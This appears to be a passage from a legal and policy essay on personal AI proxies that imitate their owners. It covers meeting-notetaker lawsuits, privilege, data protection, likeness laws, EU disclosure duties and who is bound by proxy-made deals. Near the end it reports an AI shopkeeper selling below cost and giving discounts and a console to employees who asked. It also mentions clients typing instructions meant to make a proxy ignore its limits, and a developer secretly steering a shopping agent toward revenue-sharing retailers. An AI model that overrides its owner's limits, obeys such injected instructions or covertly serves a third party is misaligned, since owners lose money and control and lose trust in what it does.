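Another suit concerns Granola, a notetaker that captures sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so no extra participant appears in the meeting. The plaintiff alleges in a complaint filed in July 2026 that the company advertises this as an advantage. Bleicher and Landis report that Granola offers notices, such as a message in the meeting's chat, but the customer has to turn them on. Granola also allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models by default on some plans. The customer can opt out, but the other people in the meeting have no such setting. The plaintiff argues that Granola can't rely on the customer's consent because its alleged violations of CIPA and other laws trigger the exception in the federal act.

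These cases help people who speak on calls more than people who write messages. CIPA's interception rule covers communications in transit, and OpenAI's Messages plugin reads Ruth's texts after they have arrived on Tom's disk. In *Thele v. Google*, a suit over the Gemini assistant's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet, a federal judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026. The plaintiffs, who have since amended their complaint, had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed or explained how it harmed them, and they could switch the features off. Ruth doesn't have that option on Tom's account, so it would not count against her, but she would find it even harder to learn what the software had read.

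### When one party is a lawyer

PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start, without waiting for the courts. Lawyers have more to lose than most participants because their communications with clients are privileged, which means the other side in a lawsuit can't normally demand to see them. A client can lose that protection by sharing the communications with an outsider.

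Text messages raise the same danger. After the release of OpenAI's Messages plugin, Holland & Hart warned lawyers that local processing is reassuring but doesn't settle whether messages remain confidential. The firm suggests asking whether the plugin processed lawyer-client messages, whether this exposed their content beyond the client's device, and whether the client acted as if she expected confidentiality. A client who asks ChatGPT to summarise her lawyer's texts may not realise that she has given the other side an argument that they aren't confidential, and the lawyer can't see what software she has installed.

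An early American ruling, *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), gives reason for caution. A criminal defendant had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports about his defence, which he then gave to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that privilege did not cover the reports, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Asking an AI to find a lawyer's existing message is different, so the ruling doesn't settle whether that message stays privileged.

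A lawyer who wants a proxy needs her clients' permission. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers should obtain a client's informed consent before putting information about the case into a generative AI tool that learns from what users enter, and that standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers and clients would be wise to leave their messages to each other out of a proxy's archive. The owner loses little by this, since few people want a proxy to discuss their legal affairs.

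### People copied without being asked

COLLEAGUE.SKILL lets anyone with a colleague's messages produce a persona file of that colleague. In Europe, a team that does this at work is processing personal data and needs a legal ground, even if the file omits the colleague's name, because the GDPR covers information about any identifiable person. That probably includes the unnamed television critic whom Xiang and colleagues used as an example. An employer has a reasonable interest in keeping a departing engineer's checklist for reviewing code. It would struggle to justify keeping her jokes, temper and turns of phrase, and she could object. The tool separates work habits from personal manner, which is therefore useful legally as well as practically.

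The household exemption can work against the person copied. Suppose a man uses the tool's setting for private relationships to turn years of messages into a file of his former partner, then talks to it alone on his own computer. If that counts as purely personal, she has no claim against him under data protection law, although she might find this the most disturbing use. He would lose the exemption if he published the file, and depending on what he did with it, she could turn to harassment or privacy law. Employees in the United States have a different problem, because employers there generally control work accounts and can use their contents.

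In March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin sued Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly, under New York and California laws against using a person's name commercially without consent. Grammarly's Expert Review feature had offered AI-written advice in the names of real writers and scholars, living and dead, without permission. Superhuman withdrew the feature.

Her case differs from a proxy built on private messages because the writers' work was already public. The company used their names to give its advice authority. If the feature had given the same advice without naming anyone, her claim would have been much weaker, because neither copyright nor the traditional law on names and faces protects a writing style as such. A person whose manner someone copies anonymously would have to rely on data protection law, and Americans mostly lack that protection.

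### Replicas of the dead

Start-ups now use dead people's emails, photographs and voice recordings to create simulations that relatives can talk to, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Jack Manning, a doctoral candidate at the University of Colorado Boulder who studies this use of AI, became interested after his family spent years raising money for a memorial project for his sister.

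The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, but it lets each country add its own rules. Danish data protection law continues to apply for ten years after a person's death, and French law lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data after they die. Elsewhere in Europe, data protection law may not require a company to get the estate's permission before building a replica from a dead person's letters. The company still has to respect the rights of living people who appear in them. If Tom died and his sister commissioned a replica, Ruth would keep her rights over her messages.

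American law on the use of a dead person's identity comes mainly from the states and concerns its commercial value. Since 2025, California has required the estate's consent for many uses of a digital replica of a dead personality's voice or likeness in films and sound recordings, for 70 years after death. New York protects dead performers for 40 years. Legislators wrote these rules with actors and singers in mind, so the rules do little for a grandmother whose family can't agree about a chatbot of her. People can address this by saying in a will or a signed letter whether anyone may make a replica of them, who may talk to it, and when to delete it. Courts may not enforce every such instruction, but relatives would at least know what the person wanted.

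### Laws on likeness and digital replicas

Legislators have been quicker to protect faces and voices than private messages. The best-known example is a Danish bill that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced on 8 October 2026, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a selfie of hers into a video in which she appeared to speak. The bill would make it unlawful to share realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without consent, and would oblige platforms to remove them quickly. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that it follows a political agreement from June 2025. An earlier draft was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but Danes don't yet have this right, and Stampe now hopes the law will take effect in the new year.

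The protection would last for 50 years after death. People would enforce it through the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules on how platforms handle illegal content, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The draft exempts satire, parody and social criticism unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger others, according to the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts.

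Critics doubt that such a right belongs in copyright law. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, call the proposal fundamentally flawed in both its concepts and its purpose. Copyright exists to encourage people to create works, and a person's face is not created for sale. The practical argument for using copyright is that platforms already have procedures for removing infringing material, and people whose voices have been cloned want the clones taken down the same day. Cyprus was persuaded and has already adopted a law modelled on the Danish bill. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*, the law protects everyone's voice, form, biometric features and behavioural features until 50 years after death, but the government enacted it without public consultation or parliamentary debate.

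In the United States, protection varies by state. Most states recognise some right to control the commercial use of one's name or likeness, through statutes or court decisions. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, expressly protects voices, including simulated ones. It also applies to companies that distribute tools whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Illinois added digital replicas to its publicity law in 2025.

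Congress has not yet passed a general law. The NO FAKES Act would give every individual a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, according to Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. It would make both producing and distributing an unauthorised replica unlawful, whereas the Danish bill concerns sharing. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to its lead sponsors' announcement, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) records that the committee substituted an amended text. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns and that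 Senator Alex Padilla noted the burdens on platforms. If the bill hasn't become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

These measures would do little about a text-only proxy, because Tom's proxy could imitate Ruth's prose perfectly without using her face or voice. The Cypriot law mentions behavioural features, but it does so in a rule about deepfakes, which a court would have to stretch to cover a file describing how someone writes emails. The rules on data protection, confidentiality and names matter more for a text proxy, and likeness law becomes important when a builder adds a voice or an avatar.

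### One archive, four uses

Suppose Tom lives in the EU and his archive contains his texts with Ruth and others, his work email, and recordings of video meetings with a colleague in California. He uses a commercial service that acts only on his instructions and trains nothing else on his records. The permissions he would need change with the use:

| Use | From Tom | From Ruth and others in the messages | From people on the recordings |
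|---|---|---|---|
| Tom searches the archive for himself | Agreement to the service, and his employer's permission to connect work email | None under the GDPR, because the household exemption probably applies | Everyone's consent before recording |
| Tom's employer runs a proxy of him for colleagues | A contract or other valid ground that says what the proxy may do; his consent alone is weak because he depends on the employer | No individual consent for ordinary work email if legitimate interests apply, but notice and a chance to object; explicit consent for health details, or leave Ruth's thread out | Consent before recording, and notice that the employer will reuse the transcripts |
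| Tom opens a proxy with his voice to the public | Specific consent to the voice clone and each further use | Explicit consent for sensitive messages; in practice, consent for any private message | Consent to the recording and to public use |
| Tom's sister commissions a replica after his death | His written permission if he left one, or his estate's where local law requires it | None for a replica that she uses alone, if the household exemption applies; the same as for Tom's public proxy if strangers can talk to it | Consent to the original recording, and to any public use |

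## Whether people know they are dealing with a proxy

Even if Tom obtained every permission in that table, including Ruth's, she still might not know which replies on her phone came from his proxy. If the proxy is labelled, as Lennybot is by its name, she knows that software is answering and only has to decide how far to trust it to represent its owner. If Tom authorised the proxy but didn't mention it, she reads "of course, what time?" as his promise. If an impostor is running it, perhaps with a stolen persona file, Tom knows nothing about the conversation.

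Impostors already use invented characters, but one who copies a real friend starts with trust that a stranger has to earn. In romance-baiting, a scammer builds an online relationship before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) puts reported American losses from such scams at more than $4 billion. In its study, people chatted with an AI designed to win their trust and were told this only afterwards.

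Impostors break fraud laws and, in some places, laws against unauthorised replicas. The law is less clear when owners send out their own proxies without disclosing them, and these proxies are probably harder to notice.

### Why people seldom notice

People generally assume that a correspondent is who they claim to be. This is usually sensible, since until recently messages from a person's number almost always came from that person.

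Most players in the Illinois game didn't suspect a machine, even though the aim was to spot an impersonator. At the end of each session, before revealing the deception, Wellyanto and colleagues asked the 20 friends whether any player might have been an AI. Six said they had suspected one. The question may have prompted suspicions they hadn't had during the game, and nobody measured how many would have suspected an AI in a game played only by humans. With 20 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. None of the six mentioned reply speed, and the median human took 26 seconds to answer, about as long as the proxy.

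In ordinary life, an owner has two more advantages. Ruth has no reason to look for an AI, and the message comes from Tom's own account. Existing security checks make this worse because they only verify the account a message came from. For example, many mail services attach a digital signature (DKIM) showing that a message came through the sender's domain. A message that a proxy sends from Maya's mailbox passes this check too.

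Careful reading doesn't help people much in recognising AI-written text. Andersson and Elmqvist cite research in which people could not reliably identify it, and in which readers found a well-tuned system's text more natural than human writing. Detection software is also unreliable, according to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), especially as models and writers' editing habits change. Readers therefore depend on writers to disclose AI use, and few writers do so yet.

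Close friends have some protection. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that slips such as their proxy's overused emojis may naturally limit undisclosed impersonation. This protection is weak because a better model or prompt could remove the slips, and it doesn't help Maya's clients, who don't know how she uses emojis.

### How people react when they think a machine wrote the message

*The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) describes the experiment closest to a working proxy. The researchers trained an AI on the earlier communications of Wade Foster, chief executive of the software company Zapier, and asked employees to tell its answers from his. Employees correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time, somewhat better than guessing. They mistook about four in ten of its answers for his, even though they knew to look for an AI.

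Employees also rated answers as less helpful when they believed the AI had written them, whether or not it had. The belief may not have caused the low ratings, because people may attribute a poor answer to a machine. So the researchers ran a second study, in which they showed a general audience public statements by several chief executives and AI imitations of them, and chose the labels themselves. Labelling an answer as AI lowered its score, whatever its source. A chief executive whose staff suspect him of using a proxy may therefore get lower ratings even for answers he wrote himself.

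Among people who know each other, revealing AI use affects judgments of character more than judgments of usefulness. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) compared reactions to messages in four scenarios covering personal and professional contacts, including close ones. Participants who learned that an AI had generated a message formed a much worse impression of its sender than those who believed a person had written the same words. When nobody mentioned AI, participants' impressions were virtually the same as when they knew a human had written the message. Even prompting them to consider that an AI might have written all of it lowered their opinion only a little.

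Participants also underestimated how often other people, especially those close to them, use chatbots to write messages. Almost half of the participants had done so themselves in the previous two weeks, but they apparently didn't conclude that their friends do too.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust even among people who already suspected it. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a belief that using AI is less legitimate. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites work in which recipients took disclosed AI use as a sign of low effort and insincerity.

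Some of this reaction is justified. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people see a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Ruth does learn more about Tom from a kind message he wrote himself than from the same words sent by his proxy. She is mistaken only if she also trusts the practical information less, such as the time he will pick her up.

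These studies mostly measured first impressions, and a scenario can't show what happens to a friendship when one friend discovers a year of automated replies. *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of crisis counselling, suggests that how people respond to suspicion matters. When clients suspected that their counsellor was using AI, counsellors who acknowledged the doubt and reassured them achieved markedly better outcomes than those who avoided the subject. The reassurance may not have caused the difference, since counsellors who handle doubts well may be better in other ways. But Tom can honestly offer that reassurance only if he wrote the message.

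### The incentive to stay silent

An owner who labels her proxy loses trust immediately, while one who says nothing keeps the credit for a personal message unless somebody finds out. Let d be the trust she loses by disclosing, D the trust she loses if people discover the proxy later, and p the chance that they do. Silence costs her less whenever

p × D < d.

If the chance of discovery were 30%, the share of Illinois players who suspected an AI, discovery would have to do more than three times as much damage as disclosure for honesty to be the better policy. The chance is probably lower in practice, because suspicion isn't proof and most people aren't playing a game.

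People are under the most pressure to hide a proxy from those close to them, which is also where hiding it matters most. According to *Standard-Anchored Delegation*, people who use AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close contacts. Tom might happily label an answer to his landlord as his proxy's but would be embarrassed to label one to Ruth. Writers can also persuade themselves that there is nothing to disclose. An experiment cited in the paper found that people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors.

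Failing to disclose a proxy also harms people who don't use one. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which readers trust AI-written text less when they believe that only some of the content around them comes from AI. Readers in that position can suspect anyone, so if Ruth learns that several of her friends use proxies, she may start to doubt a message that Tom spent an hour writing. Owners who don't disclose their proxies benefit from a general trust that they are weakening, which is a good reason not to leave disclosure to individual choice.

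### The duty to disclose in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. It left Article 50 almost unchanged, with one concession that gave makers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That date has passed, so all of Article 50 is now in force. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

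Two duties in the EU AI Act matter most for text proxies, and both fall on the provider, the company that makes the system. Article 50(1) requires the provider to design a system that interacts directly with people so that they know it is an AI. Article 50(2) requires the provider to put a machine-readable mark in generated text, images, audio and video, and to make available a way to detect the mark.

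The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly apply the first duty to agents that manage correspondence, make bookings or conclude contracts. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and name the person it acts for, and it should disclose its nature whenever someone asks. The Commission gives an email with an AI label at the top as an example of disclosure, and considers a vague reference to an "assistant" insufficient. That rules out signing a message "Maya's assistant", which a client could take to mean a human secretary. If a conversation mixes human and AI messages, the disclosure has to cover the specific messages the AI produced.

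The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but a proxy that imitates its owner well can hardly rely on it. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably start from them.

The Act exempts private owners from these duties if they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, but it doesn't exempt the provider. If ChatGPT answers Ruth from Tom's account without his review, the design duty falls on OpenAI. Open-source systems must comply too, although a component that isn't an AI system by itself is exempt. Article 50 therefore might not cover the makers of a persona file, even though it covers the maker of the agent that loads it. It is less clear how the Act treats a hobbyist who builds a proxy only for himself.

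A further rule applies to video and voice proxies. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must label it visibly or audibly, and the Commission's examples include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees. The rule applies regardless of the owner's consent, so an executive who sends his avatar to a board meeting in the EU would need to label it even if he had approved every word.

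### An email sent after a glance

Suppose a client sends Maya a revised design. Her proxy drafts "looks good, go ahead", and Maya glances at the draft between meetings and presses send. Whether the client should see a label depends on how much Maya did:

| How the message reaches the client | Visible notice (Article 50(1)) | Machine-readable mark (Article 50(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Maya writes it and AI corrects the spelling | No | No |
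| The proxy drafts it; Maya reads it properly and sends it | No | Yes |
| The proxy drafts it; Maya glances at it and sends it | Unclear | Yes |
| The proxy sends it by itself | Yes, including whom it acts for | Yes |

The Commission exempts AI output from the visible notice if humans have "properly reviewed and sent" it and are the main people in the conversation. It adds that the mere possibility of human review should not be used to avoid the duty to give notice. Maya went beyond that possibility by pressing send, but it is doubtful that she reviewed the message properly.

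Under the Act, a publisher of AI-generated text on matters of public interest can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) notes that the review must be substantive and include fact-checking, and that superficial checks don't count. Emails to a client aren't publications, so a court need not apply that standard to them. If it did, the result should depend on what there was to review. A glance is long enough to read four words but not to compare them with the design, and it can't be a proper review of a three-page proposal.

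A provider has to build this judgment into software without knowing what Maya was thinking. The software could add a label by default and let her remove the label once she had spent long enough on the draft. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word proposal takes two and a half minutes to read, so a program could reasonably treat a proposal approved after four seconds as unreviewed. But a timer measures only how long the draft was open, and owners would learn to wait without reading.

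Even without a label, the draft should carry the hidden mark, because Article 50(2) makes no exception for human review. The mark helps only a client who already has doubts and runs a detector. Marks in short texts are also unreliable, because a few words leave little room for a statistical pattern and retyping the message removes anything stored in the file. The Act lets anyone affected complain to a regulator, but a client who never suspects a proxy won't know to complain.

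American state laws would rarely require a notice. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, automated, so it doesn't cover Maya's mailbox. Maine's 2025 law covers AI that could mislead a consumer in trade into thinking it is human. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to say so if they clearly ask. California and New York also have disclosure rules for companion chatbots, which might cover a product like CarynAI. None of these laws covers Tom's private reply to Ruth, and they would protect Maya's client only if it counted as a consumer.

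Platforms' rules are mostly meant to stop spam. LinkedIn has long forbidden members to send messages with unauthorised automated tools, and WhatsApp's terms restrict automated messaging. Neither company can easily tell a proxy from its owner when the proxy replies at a human pace from the owner's device, and a message isn't automated if Maya pastes in the draft herself. Some AI companies go further and require disclosure. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy requires customer-facing chatbots and agents to say that they are AI at the start of a session. That rule works better for Lennybot's callers than for a client who receives one short email.

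### Labels, verified links and proof of a human

When an owner has authorised a proxy, a visible label is a direct way to tell people what they are dealing with. It costs little, and recipients need no equipment to read it. But an impostor will leave it off, and people may stop noticing it, a risk the Commission itself calls "banner blindness". Andersson and Elmqvist also cite evidence that people treat machines socially even when they know they are machines, so Ruth may feel that Tom has comforted her even if the message is labelled "sent by AI".

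A verified link between a proxy and its owner deals with impostors. It could work as follows:

1. Tom's phone or identity wallet holds a secret key, and he uses it to sign a statement that a particular agent may arrange lifts and meetings for him until June.
2. The agent attaches the statement to its messages and signs each one with its own key.
3. Ruth's messaging program checks both signatures against Tom's public key and displays "Tom's AI, authorised to arrange lifts and meetings".
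4. If Tom withdraws the authorisation, the check fails from then on.

A thief with Tom's persona file could copy his manner but couldn't produce the signatures. The Commission suggests that the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, which member states are due to offer by the end of 2026, could store this kind of credential for agents. Wellyanto and colleagues similarly propose that platforms adopt protocols for delegated identity.

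The link proves that Tom authorised the agent, but not that he knows of this message or would agree with it. It also helps Ruth only if her messaging service displays the result. If only some services did so, she couldn't treat a missing credential as a warning, because most honest messages would lack one too. An owner who wants to hide his proxy can also avoid using the link by letting the proxy write from his ordinary account, where its messages look like his own.

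Another approach to that problem is to have people verify that they are human. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, issues credentials to people after scanning their irises. But such a credential shows only that a real person holds the account, and that person could lend it to their agent. A stronger version would ask for a fingerprint or face scan each time a message is sent, much as OpenAI's wallet does for purchases. The client would then know, correctly, that Maya was present when the email was sent, but not whether she had read it.

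Proof of humanity also puts a burden on people who don't use AI. Ruth would have to scan her face to send a birthday greeting, and anyone without a suitable phone, or with a reason to stay anonymous, would look suspicious. That seems too much to ask for ordinary chat, though it might be reasonable before a large payment. Ruth's easiest check is still to call Tom about anything important, on a number she already has. Voice cloning makes this less reliable than it used to be, but an impostor would need control of Tom's phone to answer the call.

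### What would show that labels work

Experiments on disclosure have mostly measured trust, helpfulness and liking. These measures don't show whether a label prevents misattribution, where a person credits the owner with a decision the owner never made. A client could trust a labelled email from Maya's proxy less and still tell her colleagues that Maya had approved the design. She could also remember the approval and forget the label, especially after a few weeks.

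A direct test would follow working teams for two or three months. Members would agree to receive some proxy-written messages without knowing in advance which ones. Researchers would randomly assign recipients to see no label, a plain label, or a label that also showed whether the proxy was passing on the owner's words or guessing, a distinction Andersson and Elmqvist recommend. A week after each exchange, they would ask the recipient what the owner had decided and how the recipient knew, compare the answer with the proxy's log, and record whether the recipient had checked with the owner before acting.

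Two error rates would matter: how often recipients credited the owner with something only the proxy had decided, and how often they dismissed the owner's own messages as the proxy's. A label would fail if it lowered the first rate by making people doubt every message. If 40% of recipients made the first mistake without a label and 20% made it with one, about 80 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Repeating the measurement in the last month would show whether people had stopped noticing the label.

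The test should also include some unlabelled messages from a mock impostor, with participants agreeing beforehand to occasional deception. Once Ruth is used to labels on Tom's automated replies, she may take a missing label as proof that he wrote the message himself. If so, labels would reduce mistakes about honest proxies but make an impostor more convincing.

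## Who is bound by what a proxy says and does

A client who knows he is dealing with Maya's proxy still has to decide whether to rely on what it agrees to. If it quotes a price that Maya later refuses to honour, labelling it as a proxy doesn't settle whether she or the client bears the loss. Courts have long-standing rules for people who act through other people and newer rules for people who trade through machines, but they have barely begun to apply either to personal proxies.

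### How a human agent binds a principal

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. If Maya's human assistant accepted a job on her behalf, the contract would bind Maya as long as the assistant had authority.

Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent, but it covers more than explicit orders. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, it depends on whether the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants her to act as she does. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant whose employer tells him to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. Because the employer set a goal but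 no method, the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the most expensive service.

Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which calls it ostensible authority, the principal's own words or conduct must have suggested that the agent had authority, and the other party must have reasonably relied on that suggestion. If Maya introduces her assistant to clients as the person who handles prices, and the assistant gives a client a discount, her private order never to give discounts doesn't protect her from being bound by it.

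Maya can also approve a deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She might do this by saying so or by sending an invoice at the agreed price. She has to know the important facts at the time, and she can't accept only the parts of the deal that favour her.

An assistant who breaks instructions may have to compensate Maya for the loss, and one who claims authority he never had may have to compensate the client. The law can protect clients generously because the person who caused the loss can often be made to pay for it.

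### Why software doesn't fit

American agency law requires both principal and agent to be persons, and it treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A program can't consent to being an agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II* that a program also can't pay damages or appear in court.

*AI Agents are not ready* adds that agency law assumes two parties, while trainers, hosting companies, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. It also argues that an AI system can't fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. A failure of loyalty is the most worrying of these for an owner. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes how a developer could make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with it, through instructions the user never sees.

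Some scholars would treat capable programs as legal agents anyway. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for this in 2011, mainly to protect the people who use such programs and deal with them. It would give Maya a defence when her proxy exceeded its authority, but would leave the client with nobody to sue. Making the program a legal person would not by itself solve this problem. Shruti Rajagopalan, in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that non-human legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

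Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for identifying problems, such as how much discretion to allow and how to secure loyalty, but doubts that the usual remedies will work on software. An employer can offer a bonus, monitor the work or sue, but these have little effect on a program that acts faster than anyone can follow. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, partly by building limits into the systems that the program has to use and partly by training models to put the user's interests first.

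Treating the proxy as a tool seems the best starting point for now, because the client can then hold responsible the person who chose to use it and who can switch it off.

### Contracts made by machines

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* is one state's version of the rule.

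A contract needs someone who intends it, and the official comments locate that intention in the programming and use of the machine. Section 9 attributes a message to a person if it was her act or that of her electronic agent. In one example, a computer orders new stock when supplies run low, and the order is attributed to the computer's owner. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but they foresaw that AI might one day learn and act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

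Section 14 makes a contract possible, but ordinary contract law still decides whether the parties made one and on what terms. The Act covers only business, commercial and government dealings. That includes a car sale between two private people, but not Tom's promise to drive Ruth to the clinic. Courts seldom enforce promises of favours between friends anyway, so Ruth's complaint would be a moral one.

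The rules on mistakes favour the person dealing with the proxy. A client who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering brochures from a proxy can cancel under section 10 if the proxy gave him no chance to correct the error and he reports it promptly, returns what he received and has not benefited from it. If the proxy makes the mistake, its owner has no matching right and must rely on the general law, which usually releases a mistaken party only if the other side had reason to know of the error or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair.

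In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency platform caused automated trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed them. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the trades were binding. It asked what the programmer of the winning party's software had known when he wrote it, because the software could only do what he had programmed it to do. This test works badly for a language model, since nobody chooses its replies in advance.

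A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 may suit proxies better. It attributes an automated system's acts to the person who uses the system. But the other party cannot rely on an act if they knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected it. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

### From Air Canada to AB 316

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The British Columbia tribunal called this a remarkable submission because it implied that the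 chatbot was a separate legal entity. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 plus interest and fees.

The small-claims tribunal based its award on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies, not on a contract. Its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a business owner whose proxy misstates her prices.

*How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?* (Miraflor, November 2026) describes a similar dispute involving an AI assistant, in which Laura Mack of Raleigh believed her apartment complex had given her until the end of the month to pay overdue rent. If a landlord's assistant grants more time and the tenant relies on it, the landlord will struggle to deny responsibility for the extension.

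In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let them argue that Workday itself was the employers' agent, because employers had handed it part of their hiring. A company that makes proxies could face the same argument if it takes over decisions its customers used to make, although the case concerned discrimination law and not contracts.

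Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system, including someone who uses a proxy, can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, such as that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

The question of who is bound matters most when a proxy harms someone who never dealt with its owner, for example by falsely writing that a rival designer steals work. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes harm caused when a person uses AI purely as a tool, when the two plan together, and when the AI drifts into something its user didn't choose. Ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings would apply in the first case. In the second, a court would ask how much control the person had, as it does with independent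 contractors. A proxy that answers by itself is hard to fit into these categories, because its owner chose the general task but nobody chose the specific words.

### A discount the owner would have refused

Suppose Maya runs her own design studio. A client asks her proxy about a project she prices at $10,000, and the proxy, writing as Maya from her address, offers it for $8,000. He accepts an hour later. Maya had told the proxy not to change her prices and would have refused that price.

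No court appears to have decided such a case, but under the American rules the contract probably binds Maya to the $8,000 price. The message came from a tool she set up, and a 20% discount is too ordinary to make a client suspicious. Her private instruction does not affect his rights. If she had noticed within the hour, she could have withdrawn the offer before he accepted it.

The client would have a weak claim to a price of $100, because he would have reason to know that something had gone wrong. His claim would also be weak if he had typed instructions designed to make the proxy ignore its limits. Asking for a better price is normal bargaining, even if the proxy gives in too easily. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, running a small office shop, sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later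 version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

Maya would probably bear the $2,000 loss herself. A human assistant who had disobeyed her might owe her the money, but the proxy has no money, and vendors' terms usually exclude or cap this kind of claim. Product liability law is little help because it generally covers injury and property damage, not purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, expressly includes software and allows claims for destroyed or corrupted data, but it still excludes purely financial losses.

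Labelling the proxy only as "Maya's AI" would change little. Moffatt knew the answer came from a chatbot, and the airline still had to pay. Without a label, the client has an even stronger case, because he reasonably believes Maya made the offer herself. Friends in the game run by Wellyanto and colleagues could not reliably pick out a proxy, so a court could hardly expect a client to do so.

A label stating the proxy's limits could save Maya the $2,000. If each message included the line "I can discuss projects, but only Maya can agree a price", the client could not reasonably treat the offer as final. The notice has to be where he will see it. Air Canada's correct policy was on another page of the same website, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one page against another. A label such as "authorised to quote for Maya" would instead strengthen the client's case.

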